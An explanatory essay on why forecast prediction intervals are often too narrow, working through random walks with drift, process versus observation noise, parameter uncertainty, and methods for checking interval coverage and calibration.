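# Why forecast intervals are too narrow when the process is random, and how to widen them

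## What a forecast interval claims and where forecast error comes from

A forecast of a number, such as next year's sales or the size of an epidemic a month from now, usually starts as a single best guess. Many forecasters add a range to show how far off the guess could be, but these ranges tend to be too narrow. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, a guide to the statistical methods, reports that analysts typically find more than 5% of outcomes outside ranges that should contain 95% of them. One cause is that forecasters often extend a fitted curve into the future and count only the uncertainty about the curve's parameters, such as its growth rate. When the quantity itself moves partly at random, shocks accumulate over time and make the real spread of outcomes wider than the forecast range.

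A *point forecast* is the best guess of a future outcome. The *horizon*, h, is the number of time steps ahead being forecast. The *forecast error* is the outcome minus the point forecast. A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the future outcome with a stated probability, often 95%.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals, and *nominal coverage* is the share the forecaster claimed would. A single miss proves little, since a sound 95% interval misses one time in twenty, so judging coverage takes many forecasts. A forecaster can collect them without waiting years by making *hindcasts*, which are forecasts that use only the data up to some past date and are then checked against the data after it.

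An ordinary interval also applies to only one value at one horizon. Chatfield gives the example of a firm that forecasts sales for each month of the coming year and computes a 95% interval for each. The chance that sales fall outside the interval in at least one month is much greater than 5%. It would be 46% if misses in different months were independent.

### A growing quantity, in logarithms

A recovering fish stock or the sales of a new product might stand at 100 today and grow about 10% a year, with a random shock each year. Multiplying each year's growth makes the arithmetic awkward, so forecasters usually work with the logarithm of the quantity, which turns multiplication into addition. A 10% rise adds 0.095 to the natural logarithm whether the quantity stands at 100 or at 10,000. For small changes, the change in the natural logarithm is nearly the same as the percentage change (Nau,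 2014, *Notes on the random walk model*).

The *variance* measures the size of the shocks as their average squared distance from the mean. The *standard deviation* is its square root, which is in the original units. If the shocks follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within 1.96. Suppose the yearly shocks here have a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale. Then growth is between zero and 22% in roughly two years out of three.

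When two errors are independent, their variances add, but their standard deviations do not. If one error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the other 0.02, their combined variance is 0.0100 + 0.0004 = 0.0104. The combined standard deviation is therefore about 0.102, only 2% more than that of the larger error alone.

In this example, each year's value starts from the previous year's value, and the effect of a shock doesn't fade. The logarithm is therefore a *random walk with drift*, where the drift is the average step of 0.095. Real series can look very similar. Nau examined monthly changes in the S&P 500 stock index from 1950 to July 2009 and found an average rise of 0.57%, a standard deviation of 4.2%, and no significant pattern linking one month's change to the next. The normal distribution fitted the extreme changes less well. In October 1987 the index fell by 24.5%, more than five standard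 deviations, and a normal distribution produces a move that large less than once in a million months.

### Why a range for the growth rate is not a range for the outcome

Suppose the forecaster estimates the true average from 25 past yearly changes, which average 0.095. The standard deviation of her estimate is 0.10 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.02. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times that amount gives a 95% *confidence interval* for the growth rate, from 5.8% to 14.4% a year. Applied to today's value of 100, that becomes 106 to 114. This range is too narrow to be a forecast interval for next year's value, because it includes only her uncertainty about the average growth rate and leaves out the random variation in next year's growth.

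The range from 106 to 114 is for the middle of next year's possible values. Next year's actual value also depends on next year's shock. Adding the two variances gives the standard deviation of 0.102 worked out above, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 90 to 134, which is five times as wide. If a forecaster published 106 to 114 as her 95% interval, it would contain the outcome about 30% of the time.

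Even with more data, say 2,500 past changes, her prediction interval for next year would still run from 90 to 134, although her confidence interval for the growth rate would shrink to between 9.6% and 10.4%. Chatfield explains that a confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown number, while a prediction interval concerns a value that is still random when the forecaster makes the forecast. The two are easy to confuse because some textbooks, and Nau's notes, call both "confidence intervals".

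The interval from 90 to 134 extends further above 110 than below it. This asymmetry is correct and results from converting back from logarithms. The converted limits keep their 95% probability, but the converted point forecast is the median outcome rather than the average, which is slightly higher.

### Where forecast error comes from

In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman identifies at least four sources of uncertainty: the random error term, the parameter estimates, the choice of model for the past data, and whether the process behind those data will continue. Peter Ellis lists five in *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016), adding the settings that the analyst must also choose from the data, such as how many past values the model uses.

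Both lists keep randomness as a single item, and for long forecasts it pays to split it. *Process noise* hits the quantity itself. *Observation noise* is measurement error, and it changes only the record. Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*, use a fish stock to explain the difference: births and deaths change the number of fish, while an incomplete survey changes only the count. They write the two parts as separate equations, which together make a *state-space model*. For the running example the pair is:

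- log of true value this year = log of true value last year + 0.095 + process shock
- log of recorded value this year = log of true value this year + measurement error

The process shock enters the equation that calculates each year's stock from the previous year's, so its effect carries forward. The measurement error enters only the equation for that year's survey count. Suppose a fish stock grows 10% a year, and the forecaster expects 110 next year but the survey counts 99. If a cold spring killed a tenth of the fish, growth resumes from 99, and the stock in the following three years is 109, 120 and 132 instead of 121, 133 and 146. It stays 10% low until another shock raises it. If all 110 fish were there and the survey missed a tenth of them, an accurate count the following year is 121, as originally expected.

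Some quantities recover from real shocks. Auger-Méthé and colleagues also describe models of North American ducks in which growth slows as numbers rise, so a population can recover after a bad year. A process that scatters around a fixed trend line and returns to it after each shock is *trend-stationary* and is much easier to forecast far ahead than a random walk.

Observation noise in the last record before the forecast can still carry into the forecast. If this year's survey missed a tenth of the fish, the forecaster starts from 90 when the truth is 100. In the running example, this error in the *starting value* keeps her whole forecast 10% low, but in other systems it changes over time. *On the nature of prediction in ecology* describes this kind of uncertainty as growing exponentially in unstable systems and declining exponentially in stable ones.

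The 0.02 on the growth rate, given earlier, is an example of error in the *parameter estimates*. This error shrinks as data accumulate. Chatfield considers it usually minor next to the other sources once a series has about 50 observations, but it can matter in shorter series, especially at long horizons and in models with many parameters.

The *choice of model* can matter far more. Chatfield describes an exercise in which the statistician David Draper compared ten econometric models of the oil price, all using data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the selected model. Analysts normally report only that part. Oil prices after 1980 are a harsh test, and the 20% figure should not be applied to other subjects,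 but the example shows that an interval can account correctly for the noise within one model and still leave out most of the forecast error.

The last source of error is *change in the process itself*. Chatfield's examples are the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, which abruptly shifted many economic series. He doubts that any method of computing intervals will work across such a break.

The largest source of error depends partly on how far ahead the forecast is. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* breaks down the uncertainty in British projections of winter rainfall in southeast England. Natural variability and the step from global to regional detail contribute most in the near term, while uncertainty about the models contributes most in later decades. Process noise is therefore one source among several, but it is the one forecasters most often omit entirely when they extend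 a curve.

### What "random" means here

This reasoning still applies when the shocks have causes, as the cold spring and the fishing boats' catch above quota did. Nau makes the same point about the peaks and valleys in the dollar–euro exchange rate. In hindsight they happened for reasons, but what matters is whether anyone could have used those reasons to predict them from the data available beforehand. A forecaster who cannot foresee the causes faces the same spread of outcomes as if the shocks were pure chance, and she calculates the width of the interval in the same way.

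Learning more lets a forecaster reduce only one of the two kinds of randomness. Someone with good sea-temperature data can move part of the "shock" into the model and report a narrower interval, but nobody can do this for dice. Even in well-studied systems, this narrowing has limits. The climate is chaotic and varies naturally on every time scale, so some uncertainty is likely to remain however good the models become, according to *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*.

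The equivalence depends on the omitted causes being roughly independent from year to year. A slow warming of the sea would push the shocks in the same direction for decades, so treating them as independent draws each year would understate the error.

### What different models count

A *deterministic model* gives exactly one future for given parameters and a given starting point, so a single run produces a line with no range. To get a range, forecasters usually run the model many times with different parameter values, which makes it a *parameter-only model*. They read the range from the resulting set of simulated futures, called an *ensemble*. Standard time-series software starts from the noise instead. The table lists what each approach normally includes.

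| Source of error | Deterministic model, run once | Parameter-only model | Standard time-series package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process noise | No | No | Yes, in the form the chosen model gives it |
| Observation noise | No | Sometimes, added to the finished curves | Usually merged with process noise in one error term |
| Starting value | No | Sometimes, as one more parameter | Usually no |
| Parameter estimates | No | Yes | Usually no |
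| Choice of model | No | No | No |
| Change in the process | No | No | No |

In the running example, a parameter-only ensemble is a fan of smooth curves starting at 100, most of them growing at between 5.8% and 14.4% a year. The spread shows uncertainty about the growth rate but leaves out random variation from year to year, so none of the curves includes a bad year.

The omission begins when the forecaster fits the model. A deterministic curve never passes through every data point, and King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that fitting one in effect attributes all the gaps to measurement error. The effect of a truly bad year is then mistaken for an error in the survey. Even if the forecaster adds that noise back to her curves, it affects each future point separately and never carries over into the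 next.

King and colleagues compared two forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone, one from a deterministic model and one from a version with random transmission. Only the second forecast's range widened with the horizon as it should when chance accumulates. Part of the difference came instead from fitting the deterministic model to cumulative case counts, which by itself makes a forecast look too precise.

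In December 2017, as diphtheria spread through the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, Finger, Funk and colleagues used a deterministic model to estimate how many hospital beds the camps would need (*Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals*, 2019). The model's intervals accounted for uncertain parameters, an uncertain number of people infected at the start, and irregular reporting, but not for chance events in transmission. Using data up to 12 December, the final version of the model gave 303 cases for 19 December in one camp, with a 95% interval of 122 to 599, but the camp reported 54.

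The absent process noise doesn't fully explain that miss. The forecast also started from a mistaken picture of the present, because the outbreak had already peaked on 10 December and nobody could tell that from the data then available. The forecast of 20 December did better. Its interval for cases up to the end of the year was 367 to 2,183, and the actual figure was 616.

Time-series packages have roughly the opposite gap. Hyndman writes on R-bloggers that their intervals generally account only for the random error term. Ellis agrees on freerangestats.info, adding that ordinary regression software usually does allow for uncertain parameters. Statisticians call an interval that treats the estimated parameters as exact a "plug-in" interval. Helske and Nyblom write in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation* (2015) that these intervals are well known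 to be too narrow for autoregressive models, in which each value depends on earlier ones.

Hyndman notes that `rwf` and `Arima`, two functions in R's forecast package, fit the same random walk with drift, but only `rwf` accounts for the uncertainty in the drift.

In the running example, the package's omission of uncertainty in the growth rate barely changes the one-year-ahead interval, which is 90.4 to 133.8 without that uncertainty and 90.1 to 134.3 with it. Ignoring the shocks instead gives 106 to 114. At longer horizons, uncertainty in the growth rate matters more relative to the shocks, because an error in the growth rate repeats every year while independent shocks partly cancel.

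## How forecast error grows when shocks accumulate

For a random walk with drift, a forecaster can calculate exactly how the errors from shocks and from a mistaken growth rate grow with the horizon. This short calculation gives the correct width of a forecast interval and the share of that width missed by a model that includes only uncertainty about the growth rate.

### The error of a random walk forecast

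All quantities here are logarithms, as before. Call the standard deviation of the yearly shocks σ, and suppose the forecaster has watched T yearly changes, which takes T + 1 yearly records. She estimates the drift as the average of those changes and extends it h years from today's value:

- future value = today's value + h × true drift + sum of the next h shocks
- forecast = today's value + h × estimated drift
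- forecast error = h × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next h shocks

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond split the error this way for the costs of 53 technologies and credit the resulting formula to the econometrician Michael Sampson.

The shocks are independent and each has variance σ², so the sum of h shocks has variance hσ² and standard deviation σ√h. Forecasting four times as far ahead therefore only doubles the part of the error that comes from the shocks.

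The drift error behaves differently. Her average of T past changes equals the true drift plus the average of T past shocks, and that average has variance σ²/T. Whatever mistake she made, she repeats it every year, so after h years it is h times as large and its variance is h² times as large: h²σ²/T. Past shocks cause this error and future shocks cause the other, so the two are independent and their variances add:

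**error variance = hσ² + h²σ²/T = hσ²(1 + h/T)**

She needs a longer history to estimate the drift more precisely, because collecting more data within the same period would not help. When she averages the changes, every record between the first and the last cancels out, leaving the last value minus the first, divided by T. Monthly fish counts over the same 25 years would give the same estimate as yearly ones.

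The formula also assumes that σ is known. Farmer and Lafond account for having to estimate it by replacing the normal distribution with the wider Student's t distribution. With 25 past changes, the multiplier on the standard deviation rises only slightly, from 1.96 to 2.06. With five, the number they used in most of their tests, it rises to 2.78.

The table applies the formula to the running example, with T = 25 and σ = 0.10. Its last two columns give the coverage of a nominal 95% interval that accounts for only the drift error or only the shocks.

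| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from drift estimate | Standard deviation of error | Coverage, drift error only | Coverage, shocks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.102 | 30% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.245 | 58% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.374 | 71% | 90% |
| 25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.707 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.225 | 89% | 74% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 4.000 | 2.236 | 92% | 62% |

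### Why a parameter-only interval is worst at short horizons

A parameter-only model has the drift error and no shocks, so the standard deviation of its forecasts is hσ/√T. Dividing that by the correct standard deviation gives the fraction of the right width that the interval has:

**√(h/(T + h))**

With T = 25, the parameter-only interval on a log scale is √(1/26), or about a fifth, as wide as the correct one at one year ahead. It is 53% as wide at ten years and 71% at 25 years. For a stock of 100 growing 10% a year, the median forecast after ten years is 259. The parameter-only interval runs from 175 to 384, and the correct one runs from 125 to 540.

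The shortfall is largest at the start because the error from a wrong growth rate builds up over time. If the growth rate is wrong by two percentage points a year, next year's forecast is off by about 2%, while an ordinary shock moves the stock by 10% at once. The growth-rate error then increases faster than the error from accumulated shocks, and the two are equal when the horizon equals the length of the history, here 25 years.

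The parameter-only ensemble gives badly wrong answers to some questions about the near future. The chance that the stock falls next year is about one in six, but in the ensemble it is about one in a million, because nearly every plausible growth rate is positive.

More data make the parameter-only interval's coverage worse, because they narrow the range for the growth rate but don't make next year's shock smaller. With 100 past changes instead of 25, the interval for next year would contain the outcome about 15% of the time, and with 2,500, about 3%.

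The omission still matters at long horizons, even though the percentages in the table rise. On the log scale, the parameter-only interval is too short by 0.16 on each side at one year, 0.34 at ten years and 0.41 at 25 years. Coverage improves only because the uncertainty that the model does include grows faster than this gap.

### Counting the shocks and treating the drift as known

An interval that accounts for shocks but not drift uncertainty has the fraction √(T/(T + h)) of the right width, so it is nearly correct one year ahead and gets worse at longer horizons. The `Arima` function described earlier produces such intervals. In his example on R-bloggers, Hyndman simulated a random walk of 50 values and forecast it 40 steps ahead with both `Arima` and `rwf`, which includes drift uncertainty. By the formula, the `rwf` interval should be 35% wider at the last step, and the `Arima` interval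 should cover about 85% of outcomes instead of 95%.

Such a formula exists for this random walk, but Hyndman notes that most other models have no exact solution. *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) proposed approximations for the wider family of time-series models that includes the random walk.

The forecaster most needs to account for the shocks in a short-range forecast from a long series, and for uncertainty about the drift in a forecast that reaches further ahead than the data reach back. The formula can understate the error in these longer forecasts because it assumes that the true drift is constant. Farmer and Lafond point out that if the drift changes, squared errors can grow even faster than h².

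### When shocks leave no trace

Now suppose the series is trend-stationary, each shock lasts only one year, and the forecaster knows the trend line. Her error h years ahead is then the target year's shock, which has variance σ² whether h is 1 or 100. With σ = 0.10, her 95% interval always runs from 18% below the line to 22% above it.

*Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both kinds of model to Australian visitor numbers. Both estimate growth of about 0.17 million visitors a year, but the model with accumulating shocks gives much wider intervals. According to the teaching notes *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, most economists think the constant-width interval is too optimistic because outcomes fall outside it far more than 5% of the time, especially at long horizons.

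Some economists took the constant width of the intervals as an argument against trend-stationary models in general. They reasoned that nobody could be as confident about gross national product in 2200 as in 2000. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, answered that this argument works only if the forecaster knows the parameters. If she has to estimate them, the error variance of both trend-stationary and difference-stationary models grows with the square of the horizon, because an error in the estimated slope adds to the forecast error every year. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel (1992), in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, reached a matching result with Bayesian methods, in which the forecaster assigns probability distributions to the unknown parameters.

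Growing at the same rate doesn't make the errors similar in size. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the error variance of an estimated trend line, for a series that really is trend-stationary, as approximately

**σ²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)**

The last term grows with h², but it is divided by T³ because a line through T scattered points has a very well-determined slope. With T = 25 and σ = 0.10, the standard deviation of the forecast error 25 years ahead is 0.146 for the trend line and 0.707 for the random walk. Even at extreme horizons, the random walk's variance is T²/12 times as large, or about 52 times here.

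Clements and Hendry add that Sampson's result depends on T staying fixed while h increases, as when one forecaster uses the same data to look further and further ahead. If longer forecasts come with longer histories, however slowly the histories lengthen, the random walk's error variance eventually becomes far larger than that of the trend-stationary series. For forecasters who always look as far ahead as their data go back, moving from 25 years to 100 raises the standard deviation of the forecast error from 0.71 to 1.41 for a random walk. For a trend-stationary series it falls from 0.15 to 0.11, because the extra data improve the estimate of the trend line and the shocks don't accumulate.

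So the choice between the two kinds of process matters a great deal for the width of the interval, estimated parameters or not.

### Fitting a straight line to a random walk

Anyone who fits a regression line to a series on a log scale has chosen the trend-stationary model, often without noticing. If the series is really a random walk, the slope is still a reasonable estimate of the drift. Clements and Hendry put its variance at about 6σ²/(5T), only 20% more than that of the average change. But the standard error that the software reports for the slope is then too small.

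The usual regression formula assumes that the gaps between the points and the line are independent. Around a random walk they are strongly correlated, because the series stays low for years after a bad shock. Ten neighbouring points below the line may all reflect the same shock, but the formula counts them as ten independent observations. The reported standard error of the growth rate is therefore too small by a factor of order √T.

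Clements and Hendry tested this on simulated series of 100 periods, with growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%. They fitted both a trend line and a random-walk model to each series. When the data came from a random walk, the trend line's average reported standard error was 0.0430, but the standard deviation of the estimated slopes across series was 0.5146. (Both figures are multiplied by 100, so they are roughly percentage points of growth.) The reported error was too small by a factor of 12, where √T is 10. A typical 95% confidence interval would have run from about 2.4% to 2.6%, while an interval based on the actual spread of the estimates would have run from 1.5% to 3.5%. On the same data, the random-walk model had a reported error of 0.4956 and an actual error of 0.4678.

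The usual regression checks do little to reveal that a trend is spurious. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* considers random walks with no drift, in which any trend is an accident. A straight line still accounts for around 44% of the variation, however long the series, and conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend. The gaps between the line and the data also look like cycles. Correcting for the correlation between neighbouring gaps only partly fixes the tests. Most earlier work on this problem relied on simulation. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) supplied the mathematical theory and confirmed that standard F tests, which compare how well competing models fit, do not adequately distinguish a trend from a random walk.

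A regression forecast overstates how precisely growth is known. It also starts from the fitted line and ignores the current value of the series, although a random walk has no tendency to return to the line. In the running example, starting from the line makes the standard deviation of next year's forecast error 0.21, twice that of the random-walk forecast. Comparing the true error with the one that regression software would typically report shows that the software's 95% prediction interval covers the outcome about 80% of the time at one year, 50% at ten years and 36% at 25 years.

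That interval gets worse with the horizon, while the parameter-only interval in the table gets better. The difference comes from how the forecaster estimates her uncertainty about the drift. The table assumes that she used the scatter of the yearly changes, which is correct for a random walk. If she instead uses the standard error from a trend line in a parameter-only model, her interval leaves out both the shocks and most of the uncertainty about the drift.

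### The opposite mistake

A random-walk model fitted to a trend-stationary series gives intervals that are too wide. In the Clements and Hendry simulation, the model's average reported standard error for growth was 0.7081, while the actual standard error was 0.0721 (both again multiplied by 100). In a trend-stationary series, an unusually high year is normally followed by a drop back to the trend line, so the yearly changes offset one another and their average varies much less than it would if they were independent.

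The resulting interval is about right one year ahead but too wide further out. With 25 years of data and a scatter of 0.10 around the line, the reported standard deviation 25 years ahead would be about 1.0, while the actual error of the random-walk forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.24.

Both failures occur in real series. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) made hindcasts for ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, mostly from the 1870s to 2020, with 68% intervals for each variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. One of its models treats every year as an independent draw around a fixed mean, which amounts to a trend-stationary model with a flat trend. Another is a random walk without drift. The table gives median coverage across the series.

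| Years ahead | Persistent variables, independent draws | Persistent variables, random walk | Mean-reverting variables, independent draws | Mean-reverting variables, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 9% | 72% | 42% | 98% |
| 50 | 4% | 78% | 27% | 100% |

For the persistent variables, which are interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of investment in national income, leaving out accumulation made the intervals far too narrow. For variables that tend to return to a mean, such as inflation, the random walk's intervals contained nearly all outcomes, but they were too wide to be of much use. They were typically about seven times as wide as the independent model's at ten years, and 24 times as wide at 50 years.

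These percentages are less precise than they look because the hindcasts overlap heavily. Each series contains at most four separate 25-year periods and two separate 50-year periods after the initial sample. Results also varied widely between series. For the random walk on persistent variables at 25 years, the middle half of the coverage rates ran from 39% to 84%. Still, the gap between 13% and 70% at ten years is far too large to be explained by this imprecision.

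Lunsford and West put economic growth among the mean-reverting variables because they forecast the growth rate. This could mislead a reader who compares their results with the running example. If each year's growth is an independent draw, the level of output follows a random walk with drift, because each year's surprise stays in the level permanently. Their "random walk" for growth is a more extreme model, in which the growth rate itself wanders.

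A forecaster who can't tell whether a series is mean-reverting or persistent might prefer a method that doesn't require her to know. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, designed intervals to keep their coverage across a wide range of processes. In Lunsford and West's test, a version that does not assume a degree of persistence covered 73% of outcomes at ten years and 67% at 25 years for the mean-reverting variables, close to the nominal 68%. This approach helped, but it covered only 56% and 39% for the persistent variables, so a forecaster still needs to know something about the series.

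### Shocks that fade, average out or multiply

Many real processes lie between the two extremes. Suppose each year keeps a fraction ρ of the previous year's deviation from the trend. A shock of 10% with ρ = 0.8 is down to 8% after a year and about 1% after ten. With known parameters the error variance is

**σ²(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾)**

If ρ = 1, every term equals one and the sum is hσ², the same variance as for a random walk. If ρ is smaller, successive terms shrink and the sum levels off. Pollock, in *Forecasting*, shows that the limit is the ordinary variance of the series around its mean. For ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.10, the standard deviation of the forecast error never exceeds 0.167, so the random-walk figure of 0.316 for ten years ahead is nearly double the correct value.

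If shocks fade slowly, the fading makes little difference to forecast error at moderate horizons. With ρ = 0.98, a shock takes 34 years to lose half its effect, and the standard deviation ten years ahead is 0.290, close to the random walk's 0.316. The difference depends on how long shocks last relative to the forecast horizon. If shocks fade fast, their effects stop accumulating, but a model that includes only parameter uncertainty still leaves out next year's shock.

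Adding up many independent units makes the shocks to the total smaller in percentage terms. If a fishery consists of 100 equally large stocks, each with its own independent 10% shocks, the shocks mostly cancel and the total moves by only about 1% a year. A parameter-only interval for the total is still as badly calibrated, at least if the forecaster estimates growth from the total's own history, because that estimate also becomes ten times as precise. One year ahead, her interval would run from 109.6 to 110.4 when it should run from 107.8 to 112.2. It would still miss 70% of the time, but few people would care about misses of that size.

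The noise also becomes minor in relative terms when the uncertainty about parameters has some other source. Early in an epidemic of a new disease, nobody may know how contagious it is, and once thousands of people are ill, that uncertainty can outweigh the randomness of individual infections. But independence is a strong assumption, because a cold spring hits all the stocks together and a school holiday affects infections across a whole city. If the shocks to any two of the 100 stocks have a correlation of just 0.25, the total moves by about 5% a year instead of 1%, and adding more stocks barely reduces that movement.

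In chaotic systems, errors grow even without process noise. A standard toy model expresses a population as a fraction x of its maximum size and sets next year's fraction to 4x(1 − x). If one run starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301, they agree to within 0.002 after three years, but after eight they are at 0.45 and 0.72. The model is deterministic and both runs use the same parameters, so the difference comes entirely from an initial gap of a third of one percent. Such errors multiply until they are as large as the system's normal range, then stop growing.

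The √h rule is not useful for such a system. Koop and colleagues give the corresponding result for a series with random shocks: when ρ is greater than one, the effect of each shock grows instead of persisting unchanged or fading, and the error variance grows exponentially. A forecaster whose errors grow faster than a random walk's therefore shouldn't simply enlarge σ. In the toy population model, she could get a realistic range from a purely deterministic ensemble if she started the runs from all the current values consistent with her measurements.

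## Testing whether published intervals are wide enough

The formulas for interval width hold only if the series behaves as the model assumes. A forecaster can test this by making hindcasts from successive past dates and counting how many outcomes fall inside their intervals. At each date she has to choose the model and estimate its parameters again, using only the data up to that date. If she chose the model once from the whole series, later data would influence her forecasts and make her intervals look better than they are.

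### Counting misses at each horizon

In an example from the online tutorial *Evaluating a prediction interval*, five of six outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals. This 83% coverage is weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow, because well-calibrated 95% intervals would miss at least one of six independent outcomes 26% of the time. With 100 independent hindcasts, well-calibrated intervals would usually cover between 91% and 99% of outcomes, so 83% coverage would be hard to explain by chance.

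The forecaster should count how many outcomes fall inside the intervals separately at each horizon. In the running example, the parameter-only interval covers 30% of outcomes one year ahead and 83% at 25 years, and an average would hide how low the one-year coverage is. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If a method's 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes one month ahead and 91% a year ahead, the average is 95%, although the intervals are too wide at one month and too narrow at a year.

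*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared calibration error measured separately at each horizon with the error measured by pooling horizons, using 14 pretrained forecasting networks and 55 datasets. The separate measurements gave a larger error in 98% of cases, and the error was 40% larger on average. Some of that gap arises by chance because each horizon has a smaller sample, but the gap was too large to be due to chance in 86% of the cases with at least 50 forecast periods.

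Averages can also hide errors that depend on the date or on the forecast itself. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) computes coverage over a moving window of 100 forecasts, because a method whose intervals are too narrow at some times and too wide at others can still have the right average coverage. In the 14-network test, one network looked well calibrated on traffic speeds overall, but when it forecast congestion, 29% of the speeds exceeded its 90th-percentile forecast, rather than the expected 10%.

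### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage alone is easy to get right with useless intervals. A forecaster could give an infinitely wide range 19 times out of 20 and an absurd one the twentieth time. The *interval score*, also called the Winkler score, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

**interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome**

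The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance adds 40 to the score.

Suppose the fish stock is 100 now and 110 next year. The parameter-only interval of 106 to 114 scores 8, and the correct interval of 90 to 134 scores 44. If a cold spring leaves the stock at 99 instead, the narrow interval scores 8 + 40 × 7 = 288, while the wide one still scores 44. Over many years, with everything measured on the log scale, the narrow interval's average score is about four times the wide interval's.

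The expected score is lowest when the limits are the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If the errors are normal, an interval half as wide as the correct one scores 90% worse, and an interval twice as wide scores 68% worse.

Scores for different series are hard to combine, because a series measured in millions produces much larger scores than one measured in dozens. The M4 competition, a 2018 forecasting contest, therefore divided each score by the typical size of the series' past changes. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, used the unscaled score with 90% intervals.

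### The percentile check

Many methods produce a full set of percentiles, and a forecaster can test all of them rather than just the two limits of an interval. For each hindcast, she records the forecast percentile at which the outcome fell. If the probabilities are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. The forecasts are too narrow if too many outcomes fall at both ends, and too wide if too many fall in the middle. Too many outcomes at only one end suggest bias.

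One year ahead, 40% of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile of the parameter-only model's forecast, and another 40% fall above the 90th. The interval between those percentiles should contain 80% of outcomes but contains only 20%.

The *calibration error* is a single number that measures how far a forecast's probabilities are from the outcomes. It is the average gap between the share of outcomes that fall below each forecast percentile and the share that should, taken over the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th. It is zero for perfect probabilities and 0.17 for the parameter-only model one year ahead. For an unbiased forecast, the maximum is 0.22 whether the intervals are far too narrow or far too wide, so the forecaster has to look at the share below each percentile to tell which.

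She also has to look at the separate shares because an interval can have the right coverage even when both limits are too high or both too low. *t₀* (2026), which introduces a new forecasting network, reports them for this reason. It adds that a forecast can pass the percentile check and still be useless. A forecaster who ignores recent data and always gives the long-run distribution of the series will have percentiles that are right on average but not specific to next year.

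### Overlapping hindcasts

Suppose a forecaster has 70 years of data to test on and makes a ten-year-ahead hindcast from every possible year. She gets 61 hindcasts, but the data contain only seven non-overlapping decades. Neighbouring hindcasts share nine of their ten yearly shocks, and if the series is a random walk, their errors have a correlation of about 0.9. One exceptional year can push ten outcomes in a row outside their intervals and reduce coverage to 84%. If she treated the 61 hindcasts as independent, she would conclude that the intervals were clearly too narrow.

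She can use all the hindcasts to estimate coverage, but she should judge the estimate's precision by the number of separate periods. Adding series helps less than it seems to if the same shocks affect them all, as a recession affects the sales of many companies.

Some researchers test only on periods that don't overlap, which avoids the problem but can leave very few tests. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, did this with a recording of about two hours of traffic at a Romanian road junction. Their longest forecasts covered 30 minutes and each test also needed earlier data, so the recording had room for only two tests at that length.

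### How standard methods have done

The first large tests used series from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran in the early 1980s. Chatfield cites two follow-up studies. The first, from 1987, found evidence that forecast errors are lopsided. The second, from 1989, found that a model's errors vary more on new data than on the data used to fit it. The second finding explains much of why intervals are too narrow, because the standard formulas estimate the size of the shocks from the fitted data.

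When Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline data, the standard deviation of the one-step errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the fitted data, and the ratio was higher for more complicated networks. If the errors are normal, a nominal 95% interval that is half as wide as it should be covers 67% of outcomes.

The best-known coverage figures come from *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002). Exponential smoothing, which businesses use widely, forecasts a series from a weighted average of its latest value and the previous forecast. The paper expressed each variant of the method as a state-space model, which provides prediction intervals, and applied the models to the series from the M-competition and its successor, M3. According to Hyndman's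 later summary on R-bloggers, nominal 95% intervals covered only 71% to 87% of outcomes in data held back from the fitting.

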